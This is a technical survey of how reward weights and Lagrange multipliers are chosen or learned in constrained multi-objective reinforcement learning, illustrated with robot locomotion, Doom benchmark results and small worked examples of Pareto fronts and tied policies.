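# Learning Reward Weights by Bilevel Optimization and Meta-Learning in Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

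## Weighted rewards, cost limits and the two-level problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many tasks have several goals, so engineers usually give each goal its own reward, multiply each reward by a weight, and train the agent on the sum. Often the agent must also stay within limits, for example on energy use or damage. People mostly choose the weights by hand, but bilevel optimization and meta-learning can automate the choice. In both, an outer procedure changes the weights according to how well the agent does, while an inner procedure trains the agent within the limits.

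In *ECO*, for example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, to walk at a commanded speed. The reward is a weighted sum of twelve terms. Matching the commanded forward speed has a weight of 1.2, collisions between the robot's own limbs have −1.0, and jerky motion has −0.002. A separate constraint limits energy use. When BRUCE walks at 0.1 metres per second, its motors may use at most 60 joules in 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 watts.

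### Returns, weights and budgets

The rule by which an agent chooses actions is its policy, written $\pi$. BRUCE's policy is a neural network that reads joint positions, recent actions and the speed command, and puts out target joint positions 100 times a second. At each step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a vector of rewards, one for each of $m$ goals. The return for goal $i$ is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect:

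$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.994 in BRUCE's training, makes later rewards count slightly less.

A policy now has $m$ returns, and usually no policy is best on all of them. A robot that runs faster generally burns more energy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one return without lowering another, and the outcomes of all such policies make up the Pareto front. To train a single policy with ordinary methods, one needs a single number, and turning the vector into one is known as scalarization. The common choice is the weighted sum

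$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, J_i(\pi), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

BRUCE's negative weights fit this form if we move the minus sign into the reward. We can also scale the weights to add up to one, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies.

If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, and different weights can select different points on it. However, there may be some points that no weights select. For example, a robot might have only three gaits, with returns for speed and smoothness of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal because none beats another on both objectives. But if the weights sum to 1, the third gait always scores 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5, so the third is never selected. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018)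 note in *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, misses the concave parts of the front when it uses weighted sums. If the robot may pick a gait at random before each walk, the third gait is no longer Pareto-optimal, because an even mixture of the first two has average returns of (5, 5).

Limits enter as costs. A cost is a quantity that should stay low, and its budget is the most of it that a policy may incur on average. BRUCE's energy cost at each step is the torque at each joint times the joint's speed, in absolute value, summed over the joints. A second cost measures how far the policy's left and right sides differ, with a budget of 0.05. With $C_j(\pi)$ for the expected total (or average) of cost $j$ and $b_j$ for its budget, a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

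$$\max_\pi\; J_w(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_j(\pi) \le b_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. One advantage of limits over weights is that they have units. An engineer can derive an energy limit of 60 joules from a battery's capacity and the required walking time, but a weight of 0.02 on energy has meaning only relative to the other weights in the sum.

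### How much the weights matter

As a baseline, Huang and colleagues included energy use in the weighted sum, testing nine fixed penalties between 0.001 and 0.1. None gave a satisfactory balance. Low penalties failed to reduce energy use, and high ones made the robot unstable, with frequent falls. When they instead set a limit on energy use and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier (a penalty that rises while energy use is over the limit and falls while it is under), training converged to 60 joules and the robot stayed up for nearly all of each episode.

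That handles one trade-off. For the other twelve weights, Huang and colleagues used a configuration similar to that of an existing training package, Humanoid-Gym, since reward design was not their subject. A run takes about four hours to converge, so a brute-force search over just three values for each of the twelve weights would take 531,441 runs, or about 240 years on one machine.

HASARD, a 2025 benchmark of tasks in the video game Doom, provides a cleaner test of a single weight. It trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2) from the reward. In Remedy Rush, the agent gathers health vials and incurs a cost for each harmful item it picks up. In Volcanic Venture it collects items on platforms above lava, and in Precipice Plunge it climbs down a cave. The cost in both is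 lost health. Each cell below gives reward, then cost.

| Penalty per unit of cost | Remedy Rush (budget 5) | Volcanic Venture (budget 50) | Precipice Plunge (budget 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 / 50.49 | 128.61 / 92.23 | 609.65 / 408.35 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 441.61 / 399.14 |
| 1 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 196.93 / 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 17.64 / 2.12 | 203.46 / 1.20 |

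The same penalty has different effects in the three tasks. In Remedy Rush, the agent still exceeds the budget by about a fifth at a penalty of 1, and it collects nothing at 2. In Volcanic Venture, a penalty of 1 makes the agent too cautious. It incurs a cost of 6 against a limit of 50, while a penalty of 0.5 earns more reward and stays well within the limit. In Precipice Plunge, the cost drops from 399 at a penalty of 0.5 to about 2 at a penalty of 1, and no tested value brings it near 50. Weighted sums may be unable to reach the costs in between, or training may get stuck in one behavior or the other. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which takes the budget as an input, ended at a cost of 44.96 on this task.

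The rewards in this table are comparable only with one another. In the benchmark's main results, PPO with no penalty earned 51.64 in Volcanic Venture, while this table shows 128.61 for a penalty of 0.1, so the two sets of runs apparently use different reward scales.

Results are not always this sensitive to the weights. *LoComposition* (2026) reports a sweep of the energy weight for a four-legged robot, which learned to walk at every value tested. Higher weights made the robot more efficient but somewhat worse at crossing rough terrain. The final choice was the strongest energy penalty that still left the robot good at crossing terrain. Someone had to make that choice after training, outside the weighted sum, by judging how the trained robot behaved.

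### The two-level problem

Learning the weights means turning that outside judgement into a function and letting an algorithm improve it. Filippini (2026), in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, takes this step for computing and network systems, where the right balance can shift as conditions change: the choice of weights becomes a learning problem of its own, separate from the task. With $F$ for the judgement, the problem reads

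$$\max_w\; F\big(w, \pi^*(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*(w) \in \arg\max_\pi \big\{ J_w(\pi) : C_j(\pi) \le b_j \ \text{for every } j \big\}.$$

Among the policies that stay within the budgets, $\pi^*(w)$ is the best one under the weights $w$, and the goal is to choose $w$ so that $\pi^*(w)$ scores as high as possible on $F$. Training the policy for given weights is the inner problem, $F$ is the outer objective, and the function from $w$ to $\pi^*(w)$ is the response map. For BRUCE, $F$ might be the share of walks completed without a fall.

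| Level | Learned | Held fixed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | the policy $\pi$ | the weights $w$, the reward and cost formulas, the budgets | weighted return and costs |
| Outer | the weights $w$ | the reward and cost formulas, the budgets, $F$ | $F$, on the policy from the inner level |

*InterReal* (2026) implements most of this scheme for a system that learns to handle objects by imitation, but its outer loop has no cost budgets. PPO trains the motion policy on a weighted reward, and a second, much smaller policy sets the weights. The second policy's reward is the reduction in tracking error over a window of training time, where tracking error measures how far the joints, limbs and object are from the motion they should follow.

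The policy can sometimes be trained on $F$ directly, without weights. But $F$ may be coarse and available only at the end of an episode, such as whether the robot fell, and an agent learns faster from rewards that arrive at every step. The weighted rewards provide that feedback, and $F$ is used to adjust the weights. $F$ must differ from the weighted return, because otherwise the outer procedure could raise its score by moving all the weight to whichever reward is easiest to collect. For example, it could put all the weight on smoothness, which a robot can maximize by standing still.

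Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study a more general version in which the outer level may change the cost functions as well as the rewards. They list the case here, with fixed limits and adjustable rewards, as constrained reward design. Because the weights do not appear in $C_j(\pi) \le b_j$, changing them affects which feasible policy is optimal but not which policies are feasible. If inner training enforces the limits, the outer procedure can try any weights and every policy it scores will satisfy those limits. In practice, inner training is approximate, so a policy may exceed them somewhat.

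The formula uses "$\in$" rather than "$=$" because two policies can tie for the highest weighted return and still differ on $F$. For example, a fast, slightly rough gait and a slower, smoother one might have the same weighted sum, while only one of them stays upright when pushed. The value of $F(w, \pi^*(w))$ then depends on which policy the training happens to find. Saxena and Aggarwal instead fix the training algorithm and score $w$ by the average of the outer objective over the policies that this algorithm returns across random runs. This gives every $w$ a definite score, but the score now depends on the algorithm as much as on the task.

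### Finished policies and policies still in training

The formula assumes a fully trained policy, so in bilevel optimization the outer procedure scores $w$ only after inner training has solved its problem, at least approximately. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), for example, a generator proposes several reward designs, the outer step scores each by the validation performance of the policy trained on it, and the scores are then used to update the generator.

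Meta-learning, as the term applies to reward weights, changes the weights while the policy is still learning. In its simplest form it looks one step ahead. If the policy has parameters $\theta$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, a single training step on the weighted return leads to

$$\tilde\theta(w) = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J_w(\pi_\theta),$$

and the outer procedure asks how $F$ at $\tilde\theta(w)$ would change if $w$ were slightly different. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this construction for a coefficient in the policy's loss, with one batch of data for the step and another for judging its result. With cost budgets, the step would also include terms for the costs.

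A one-step method needs far less training for each adjustment of the weights. BRUCE's training runs consist of 2,000 policy updates each, so a bilevel method that trains every policy to the end gets information about the weights once per run, whereas a one-step method could adjust them at every update. However, the bilevel method looks for weights that lead to the best finished policy, while the one-step method looks for weights that make the next update to the current policy most useful. The most useful update may be one that helps the robot stay upright early in training and walk faster later, so a one-step method tends to produce a schedule of weights. The final weights in that schedule may not work well for training a new policy from scratch.

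Many methods fall between these two. *InterReal* updates its weights once every fixed number of training epochs and continues training the same policy, without first training it to completion. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) uses a rule with no outer objective. As a robot nears a constraint threshold during training, the rule lowers the weight on the main reward relative to the weight on the penalties. A 60-kilogram quadruped trained this way came close to zero violations over several trials, and a physical quadruped learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. These are strong results for safety during training, but the rule does not solve the two-level problem, because it reacts to penalties as they arrive and does not compare weights by the policies they lead to.

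### One weight vector or all of them

"Meta-learning" also has an older use in multi-objective work. Chen and colleagues trained a "meta-policy", a starting point from which a few further updates would reach a good policy for any weights a user might choose, rather than searching for good weights. Their procedure draws random weight vectors (30 in the experiments), trains a separate copy of the meta-policy under each for one iteration, and then updates the meta-policy with the data that the copies generate. Fine-tuning the trained meta-policy under many different weights produces a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front. Other methods feed the weights into the policy network as an extra input, so that one network covers every trade-off without fine-tuning.

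Such methods leave the choice of weights to the user, who can inspect the front before choosing. Learning a single weight vector automates that choice, so it needs an $F$ that someone trusts. The two approaches can also be combined. If one policy already covers all weights, an outer procedure could test a new $w$ without retraining, as long as that policy behaves much like one trained for $w$ alone.

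## Reward weights compared with Lagrange multipliers

The inner problem must keep every cost within its budget. This is usually done with Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with an adjustable penalty, as ECO does for energy. The Lagrange multiplier that sets this penalty resembles a reward weight because it multiplies a signal before the signal enters the sum, and an algorithm chooses its value. But multipliers are easier to learn than reward weights, because each has a budget, and comparing the cost with that budget shows whether to raise or lower the multiplier.

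### The Lagrangian

Give each cost $j$ a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_w(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j \big(C_j(\pi) - b_j\big).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds a budget, the opponent can raise that multiplier forever and push $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy stays within every budget, no bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than to set all multipliers to zero, which leaves $J_w(\pi)$. Maximizing against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the CMDP:

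$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda) = \max_\pi \big\{ J_w(\pi) : C_j(\pi) \le b_j \ \text{for every } j \big\}.$$

Lagrangian methods swap the order of maximization and minimization and solve $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. This helps because, once the multipliers are fixed, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $\sum_i w_i r_i - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$.

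In a CMDP, unlike in many optimization problems, optimizing over policies first or over multipliers first gives the same value, as long as some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) starts from the occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Every return and every cost is linear in $\mu$, and the possible $\mu$ form a convex polytope. The CMDP is therefore a linear program, and in linear programs the two orders give the same value.

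In practice, algorithms alternate between a step on the policy parameters $\theta$ and a step on the multipliers:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \Big[ J_w(\pi_\theta) - \sum_j \lambda_j C_j(\pi_\theta) \Big], \qquad \lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \eta_\lambda\, (C_j(\pi_\theta) - b_j)\big).$$

With a step size of $\eta_\lambda = 0.001$, a gait that uses 70 joules against a budget of 60 raises the energy multiplier by 0.01. If the policy meets a limit easily, the multiplier for that limit falls to zero. For an active constraint, the optimal multiplier equals the extra return the policy could gain from one more unit of budget.

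That exchange rate varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. Agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalized return with multipliers up to 1 in a simple navigation task, up to 10 for a simulated two-legged runner and up to 30 for a simulated four-legged robot. The update rule adjusts the multiplier to each task, but it can overshoot, so that costs swing above and below the budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller to damp these swings, and a method named MetaL learns the multiplier's step size with a meta-gradient.

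The multiplier step needs only a measured cost and a budget. That is surprising at first, because a higher multiplier also changes the policy that training produces. Let $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. Raising $\lambda_j$ affects $d$ directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, through the change in the best policy. But the best policy sits at a maximum of $L$, where small changes to the policy have no first-order effect on $L$. The indirect part drops out, which leaves

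$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \lambda_j} = b_j - C_j(\pi_\lambda)$$

wherever the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ is unique. This is a case of Danskin's theorem, and it depends on the policy and the multiplier sharing the same function $L$.

### One shared function or two

A learned reward weight has no such shortcut. Its outer objective is $F$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{dF}{dw} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi^*}{dw}.$$

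The trained policy maximizes $J_w$ rather than $F$, so small changes to the policy do affect $F$ and the last term remains. If $F$ is the share of walks that BRUCE completes without a fall, $w$ doesn't appear in $F$, and the last term is the only one left. To adjust the weight on smoothness, the outer procedure has to determine how increasing it would change the learned gait and how that change would affect falls.

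Could the weights use the same function as the policy, as multipliers do? Choosing $w$ to maximize the weighted return just rewards whichever goal is easiest. Choosing $w$ to minimize it is more useful. The lowest of a policy's $m$ returns equals the smallest weighted sum that any weights can give it, so maximizing the lowest return leads to the problem

$$\min_w \max_\pi J_w(\pi).$$

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops this approach and shows that the best weighted return is a convex function of $w$, so any local minimum of the outer problem is also global. The goal with the lowest return gains weight until another goal has a lower return. These learned reward weights work like Lagrange multipliers. A designer who uses them is judging that only the goal with the lowest return matters, and needs rewards on comparable scales.

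| | Lagrange multiplier | Max-min weight | Learned reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | a budget for each cost | rewards on comparable scales | an outer objective $F$ |
| Inner level | maximizes $L$ | maximizes $J_w$ | maximizes $J_w$ within the budgets |
| Outer level | minimizes $L$ | minimizes $J_w$ | maximizes $F$ |
| Outer step requires | measured costs | measured returns | the effect of $w$ on the trained policy |

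Sometimes a designer can avoid the outer loop by turning $F$ into a constraint. "At most one fall in a hundred walks" is an expected cost with a threshold, so a multiplier can enforce it. The outer loop is worth using when nobody can name a threshold, or when the evaluation comes from a source the training loop can't sample, such as a physical robot.

### LP3

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's LP3 (Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel). LP3 treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives and handles constraints by learning a preference, which sets how much each objective counts. One module improves the policy for the current preference. The other scores preferences with a fitness function and changes the preference so that the policy will meet the constraints.

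Different choices for the two modules give different algorithms. Suppose the policy module maximizes a weighted sum, and the fitness of a multiplier $\lambda$ is $\lambda\,(C(\pi) - b)$. A gradient step on that fitness raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess cost, which is the multiplier update above. Lagrangian relaxation is therefore one of these algorithms. Another learns a set of constraint-satisfying policies, for cases where the exact limit is unknown in advance. Its fitness function has to credit every preference whose policy stays within the limits, rather than steer towards a single preference.

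The policy module doesn't have to use a weighted sum either. MO-MPO, a multi-objective training method, computes a separate improvement to the policy for each objective, caps how far each improvement can move from the current policy, and then trains one policy to imitate all of them. The caps serve as the preference, so an objective with a looser cap has more influence. The versions of LP3 built on MO-MPO outperformed existing approaches on seven of nine simulated control tasks.

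In one of these tasks, a humanoid was rewarded for walking in any direction, with a limit on the average size of its actions. At a limit of 2 per step, Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues got similarly good policies from MO-MPO and the Lagrangian version. At a limit of 0.9, only MO-MPO found a policy that stayed within the limit and still walked. The researchers suggest that the Pareto front may have concave parts, which weighted sums can't reach. But the Lagrangian version also performed poorly under strict limits in a task where a robot drives to a goal past obstacles, and there the front was not concave. So concavity can't explain the whole gap, and difficulty training the multiplier is another possible cause.

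By the division above, LP3 learns a more general form of multipliers, because its preferences need not be weights. The budgets still determine which preference is right, and LP3 has no separate criterion $F$ for choosing among the policies that meet them.

### What fixed weights cannot produce

Even if training finds the right multipliers, freezing them as fixed weights on the penalties in the reward and then training an agent without constraints can fail. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this failure.

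An agent monitors an area with three regions, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or go back to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$, at least a third in $R_2$, and as much as possible of the rest in $R_0$. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin flip at every step. In the long run, the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each region.

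Weights now replace the two requirements. Each step in $R_0$ earns 1, each step in $R_1$ earns $\lambda_1$, and each step in $R_2$ earns $\lambda_2$. The table gives the best behaviour among policies that depend only on the current region.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both below 1 | return to $R_0$ at every chance | $R_1$ and $R_2$ share half the time but need two thirds |
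| larger weight at least 1, other weight smaller | avoid the region with the smaller weight | that region gets no time |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, above 1 | settle in $R_1$ or $R_2$ and stay there | the other region gets no time |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | anything | every policy earns 1 per step |

An agent could exploit a loophole in the third row by choosing its region with a coin flip at the start and then staying there. Averaged over many runs, it would spend half its time in each region, which meets both requirements in expectation. But every run would miss one requirement completely, and the agent would spend no time in $R_0$.

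The last row contains every policy, including the solution. The weights of 1 are the correct multipliers. With them, the Lagrangian is $1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ for every policy, which equals the best possible share of time in $R_0$. The two orders of optimization therefore give the same value, but knowing the multipliers does not narrow down the policy.

The cause of the problem in this small example is general. For any fixed reward, at least one optimal policy never randomizes, but constrained problems often have only randomized solutions, like the coin flips here. A randomized policy can be optimal for a fixed weighted reward only if it ties with policies that don't randomize. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore expect such ties to be common.

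Learned reward weights can have the same problem. In the earlier example, the two gaits have returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10). If $F$ is the smaller of the two average returns, the even mixture is best, at (5, 5). Unequal weights select one gait, so $F$ is 0. Equal weights make both gaits and every mixture of them tie, so an outer loop that finds these ideal weights can still get any $F$ from 0 to 5, depending on which policy training returns.

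Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result for problems with finitely many states and actions. If a score always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the policy with the best score lies on the Pareto front, and mixing at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives produces it. Outer objectives of this kind are common. But when the best policy needs a mixture, fixed weights alone can't single it out.

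### Carrying the multipliers in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by never freezing the multipliers. They give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, so that it becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$. During training they draw $\lambda$ at random and teach the policy to maximize the matching weighted reward, which any standard algorithm can do. Once the agent is in use, the multipliers change every $T_0$ steps:

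$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda\, (c_i - \hat{p}_i)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the required share of time in $R_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share over the last $T_0$ steps.

In their run of the monitoring problem, $T_0$ is 10 and $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.5. Ten steps away from $R_1$ raise $\lambda_1$ by 1/6, and ten steps spent entirely in $R_1$ lower it by 1/3. Each multiplier effectively records how far the agent's time in that region has fallen short of the requirement. When $\lambda_1$ passes 1 and is the larger of the two multipliers, the policy switches from leaving $R_1$ at once to staying there. $\lambda_1$ then falls, and the policy switches back. None of these policies meets the requirements, but the share of time in $R_1$ averages 1/3 over 1,000 blocks of ten steps.

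They also proved that, under mild assumptions, an agent run this way satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size $\eta_\lambda$. They did not prove that the process converges to one good policy that an engineer could save and deploy without the multipliers, and in the example it does not.

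Ordinary Lagrangian training goes through the same switches, but more slowly. In the monitoring problem, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile, the debt kept growing. Whenever training stops, the current policy violates a requirement. An average of all the policies from training would work, but averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical.

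In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four regions of a square field. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extended the idea to electricity use, with up to 1,000 agents under a shared limit on grid load. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier and adjusts it to agree with its neighbours' copies. The agents served their demand within the limit, at a cost within 0.2% of what a central controller achieved, but when they did not exchange multipliers, they met the limit only by postponing their demand forever.

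Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, address a weakness of changing multipliers. Each update changes the reward, so an agent that is still learning how its environment works has to plan for a moving target. They put the running total of constraint violation, $z$, into the state instead, and leave the reward function fixed:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

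where $z'$ is the total after the action. The function $\Phi$ is flat while $z$ is negative, curves upward as violation builds up, and eventually becomes a straight line. Its slope is the penalty for a little more violation, so it does the work of a multiplier: zero for an agent with no debt, and larger as the debt grows, up to a fixed maximum.

Their algorithm keeps both the lost reward and the total constraint violation after $T$ steps to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for problems with a finite number of states where the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, except for some states that it may leave for good. Earlier efficient methods for this setting guaranteed only order $T^{2/3}$. The experiments ran for $T = 32{,}000$ steps, at which $\sqrt{T}$ is about 180 and $T^{2/3}$ about 1,000, ignoring constants. In these experiments, the algorithm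 also lost less reward and violated the constraints less than a recent method that uses multipliers.

### Breaking the tie with an entropy bonus

All of this extra machinery is for problems where policies tie, and a small change to the objective can remove the ties. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already add an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions less predictably. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the constrained problem with a general regularizer $f$,

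$$\max_{\mu}\; r^\top \mu - f(\mu) \quad \text{subject to the cost limits},$$

where $r$ and $\mu$ list the rewards and visit frequencies for all pairs of state and action. In their Proposition 3.4, $f$ is strictly convex and some policy meets the limits with room to spare. Multipliers $\xi^*$ then exist such that the constrained optimum is the unique solution of an unconstrained problem with reward $r - \Psi \xi^*$, where $\Psi$ holds the costs. The proof is short. With the right multipliers, the constrained optimum also maximizes the Lagrangian. Strict convexity of $f$ gives the Lagrangian only one maximizer, so the two must be the same. They also show that an entropy bonus on the policy satisfies the condition.

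Their counterexample for the case without regularization has one state and two actions. Action 2 earns 1, action 1 earns nothing, and the agent may choose action 2 at most 3/4 of the time. Without a bonus, the multiplier is 1, both actions earn nothing after the penalty, and every policy ties. Now add an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. For a penalty $\xi$ on action 2, the best policy chooses it with probability

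$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\xi)/\beta}}.$$

Setting $p = 3/4$ gives $\xi = 1 - \beta \ln 3$, or about 0.89 for $\beta = 0.1$. An agent trained with that fixed penalty and no constraint will choose action 2 with probability 3/4.

In the monitoring problem, when every region earns 1, any entropy bonus makes the fair coin flip the unique best policy, because it is the most random one. This is partly luck, since the weights would have to change as well if the agent needed to spend 40% of its time in $R_1$ and 20% in $R_2$.

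A fixed reward can reproduce the constrained optimum, but I expect the result to be fragile when the bonus is small.

 

With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty that is 0.04 too low raises the share of action 2 from 75% to 82%, which breaks the limit slightly. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same error raises it to 99%. A larger bonus reduces the effect of errors in the penalty but changes the problem more, and can lower the reward per step by up to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The right penalty also depends on the budget and on how the environment responds to actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward with the penalties folded in may not transfer when either one changes. A multiplier that keeps updating can adjust to the change.

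### Concave fronts

LP3's suggestion that the humanoid's Pareto front has concave parts seems to conflict with a theorem. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) showed that the returns that stationary policies can achieve form a convex set. (Stationary policies use the same rule at every step, and the rule may be randomized.) The Pareto front lies on the boundary of this set, so it can't have concave parts. Luo and Pappas show that for long-run averages the set is a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. Neighbouring corners differ in the action for one state, and randomizing in that state reaches any point on the edge between them. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) places the front on the boundary of a convex polytope for discounted returns too.

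However, the theorem covers all randomized policies, and a robot's neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose a robot chooses an effort $u$ between 0 and 1, which gives a speed of $u^2$ at a cost of $u$, and its average cost must stay within a budget of 0.5. The best fixed effort is $u = 0.5$, for a speed of 0.25. A robot that can randomize could instead use full effort half the time and none otherwise, for an average speed of 0.5 at the same average cost. The fixed-effort policies have a concave front, and randomizing between its two endpoints adds the straight line that connects them.

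No multiplier makes 0.5 the best effort for the fixed-effort robot. The Lagrangian is $u^2 - \lambda(u - 0.5)$, so full effort is best when $\lambda$ is below 1 and no effort is best when it is above 1. The two orders of optimization now also give different values. Minimizing over $\lambda$ last gives a value of 0.5, while the best fixed effort within the budget gives 0.25.

The humanoid may be in a similar position. Policies for continuous control usually draw each action from a bell curve around a single preferred action, which can't represent a choice between starting to walk and staying down. If a good gait used actions of average size 2, a humanoid that walked in 45% of its episodes and lay still in the rest would meet the limit of 0.9 on average. That mixture belongs to the convex set in the theorem, but with a single bell curve, training has to find a gentler gait instead, and the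 gentler gaits may lie on a concave stretch.

Constraints can reach points on a concave stretch of the Pareto front that weighted sums can't. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues use this in IPRO, which finds a Pareto front by solving a sequence of constrained single-objective problems. If the solver for those problems uses a Lagrangian, it will skip the same points that weighted sums miss. A designer may well prefer a point on the concave stretch to the mixture above it, since few people want a robot that stays on the floor more than half the time to meet its energy budget.

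## Choosing the outer objective

A two-level method moves the designer's judgement from the reward weights to the outer objective $F$. If the designer objects to a robot that spends half its time on the floor, $F$ should reflect that objection. The designer no longer has to guess that jerky motion deserves a weight of −0.002, but still has to decide what makes one trained policy better than another. That is usually easier, because people can watch and measure a finished policy.

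### What the outer objective can measure

| Outer objective | Example for a walking robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| True task return | share of walks completed without a fall | takes many runs to measure |
| Held-out loss | speed error on terrain left out of training | depends on which cases the designer holds out |
| Distance from feasibility | joules above the energy budget | zero for every feasible policy |
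| Coverage of the Pareto front | range of speed and energy trade-offs | needs several trained policies per score |
| Human preferences | which of two gaits engineers prefer | slow and noisy, and people disagree |
| Several objectives at once | falls and speed error, scored separately | someone still has to choose a trade-off |

The true task return suits tasks with one clear measure of success. A held-out loss guards against weights that work only in the training conditions. Some methods that adjust weights during training use the loss of the critic, the network that predicts returns. Distance from feasibility is useful when inner training often produces policies that violate the constraints, but it can't rank two policies that both satisfy them. Coverage suits a designer who wants a set of policies to choose from. It is usually measured by hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that at least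 one policy in the set matches or beats. If the objective is based on human preferences, the outer loop may need more comparisons than people can supply. Designers can train a model to predict those preferences, but the model's errors then become part of $F$.

### Why $F$ must differ from the weighted return

It is tempting to skip this choice and let the outer level maximize the weighted return as well. Let $V(w)$ be the highest weighted return of any feasible policy:

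$$V(w) = \max_\pi \big\{ J_w(\pi) : C_j(\pi) \le b_j \ \text{for every } j \big\}.$$

For any single policy, $J_w(\pi)$ is linear in $w$. $V$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Now write $e_i$ for the weight vector that puts everything on reward $i$. Any $w$ is an average of these corners, with $w_i$ as the share of corner $i$, and convexity gives

$$V(w) \le \sum_i w_i\, V(e_i) \le \max_i V(e_i).$$

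Therefore, no mixture of rewards can beat the best single reward. An outer loop that maximizes $V$ gains nothing by keeping more than one goal, and normally ends with all the weight on the goal with the highest achievable return. Cost budgets don't prevent this, because the set of feasible policies is the same for every $w$.

Suppose three policies have returns $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 0.8)$ and $C = (0.6, 0.6)$. If the weights on the two rewards are $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$, the policies score $w_1$, $0.8(1 - w_1)$ and $0.6$.

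| First weight $w_1$ | Best policy | $V(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | B | falls from 0.8 to 0.6 |
| 0.25 to 0.6 | C | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 1 | A | rises from 0.6 to 1 |

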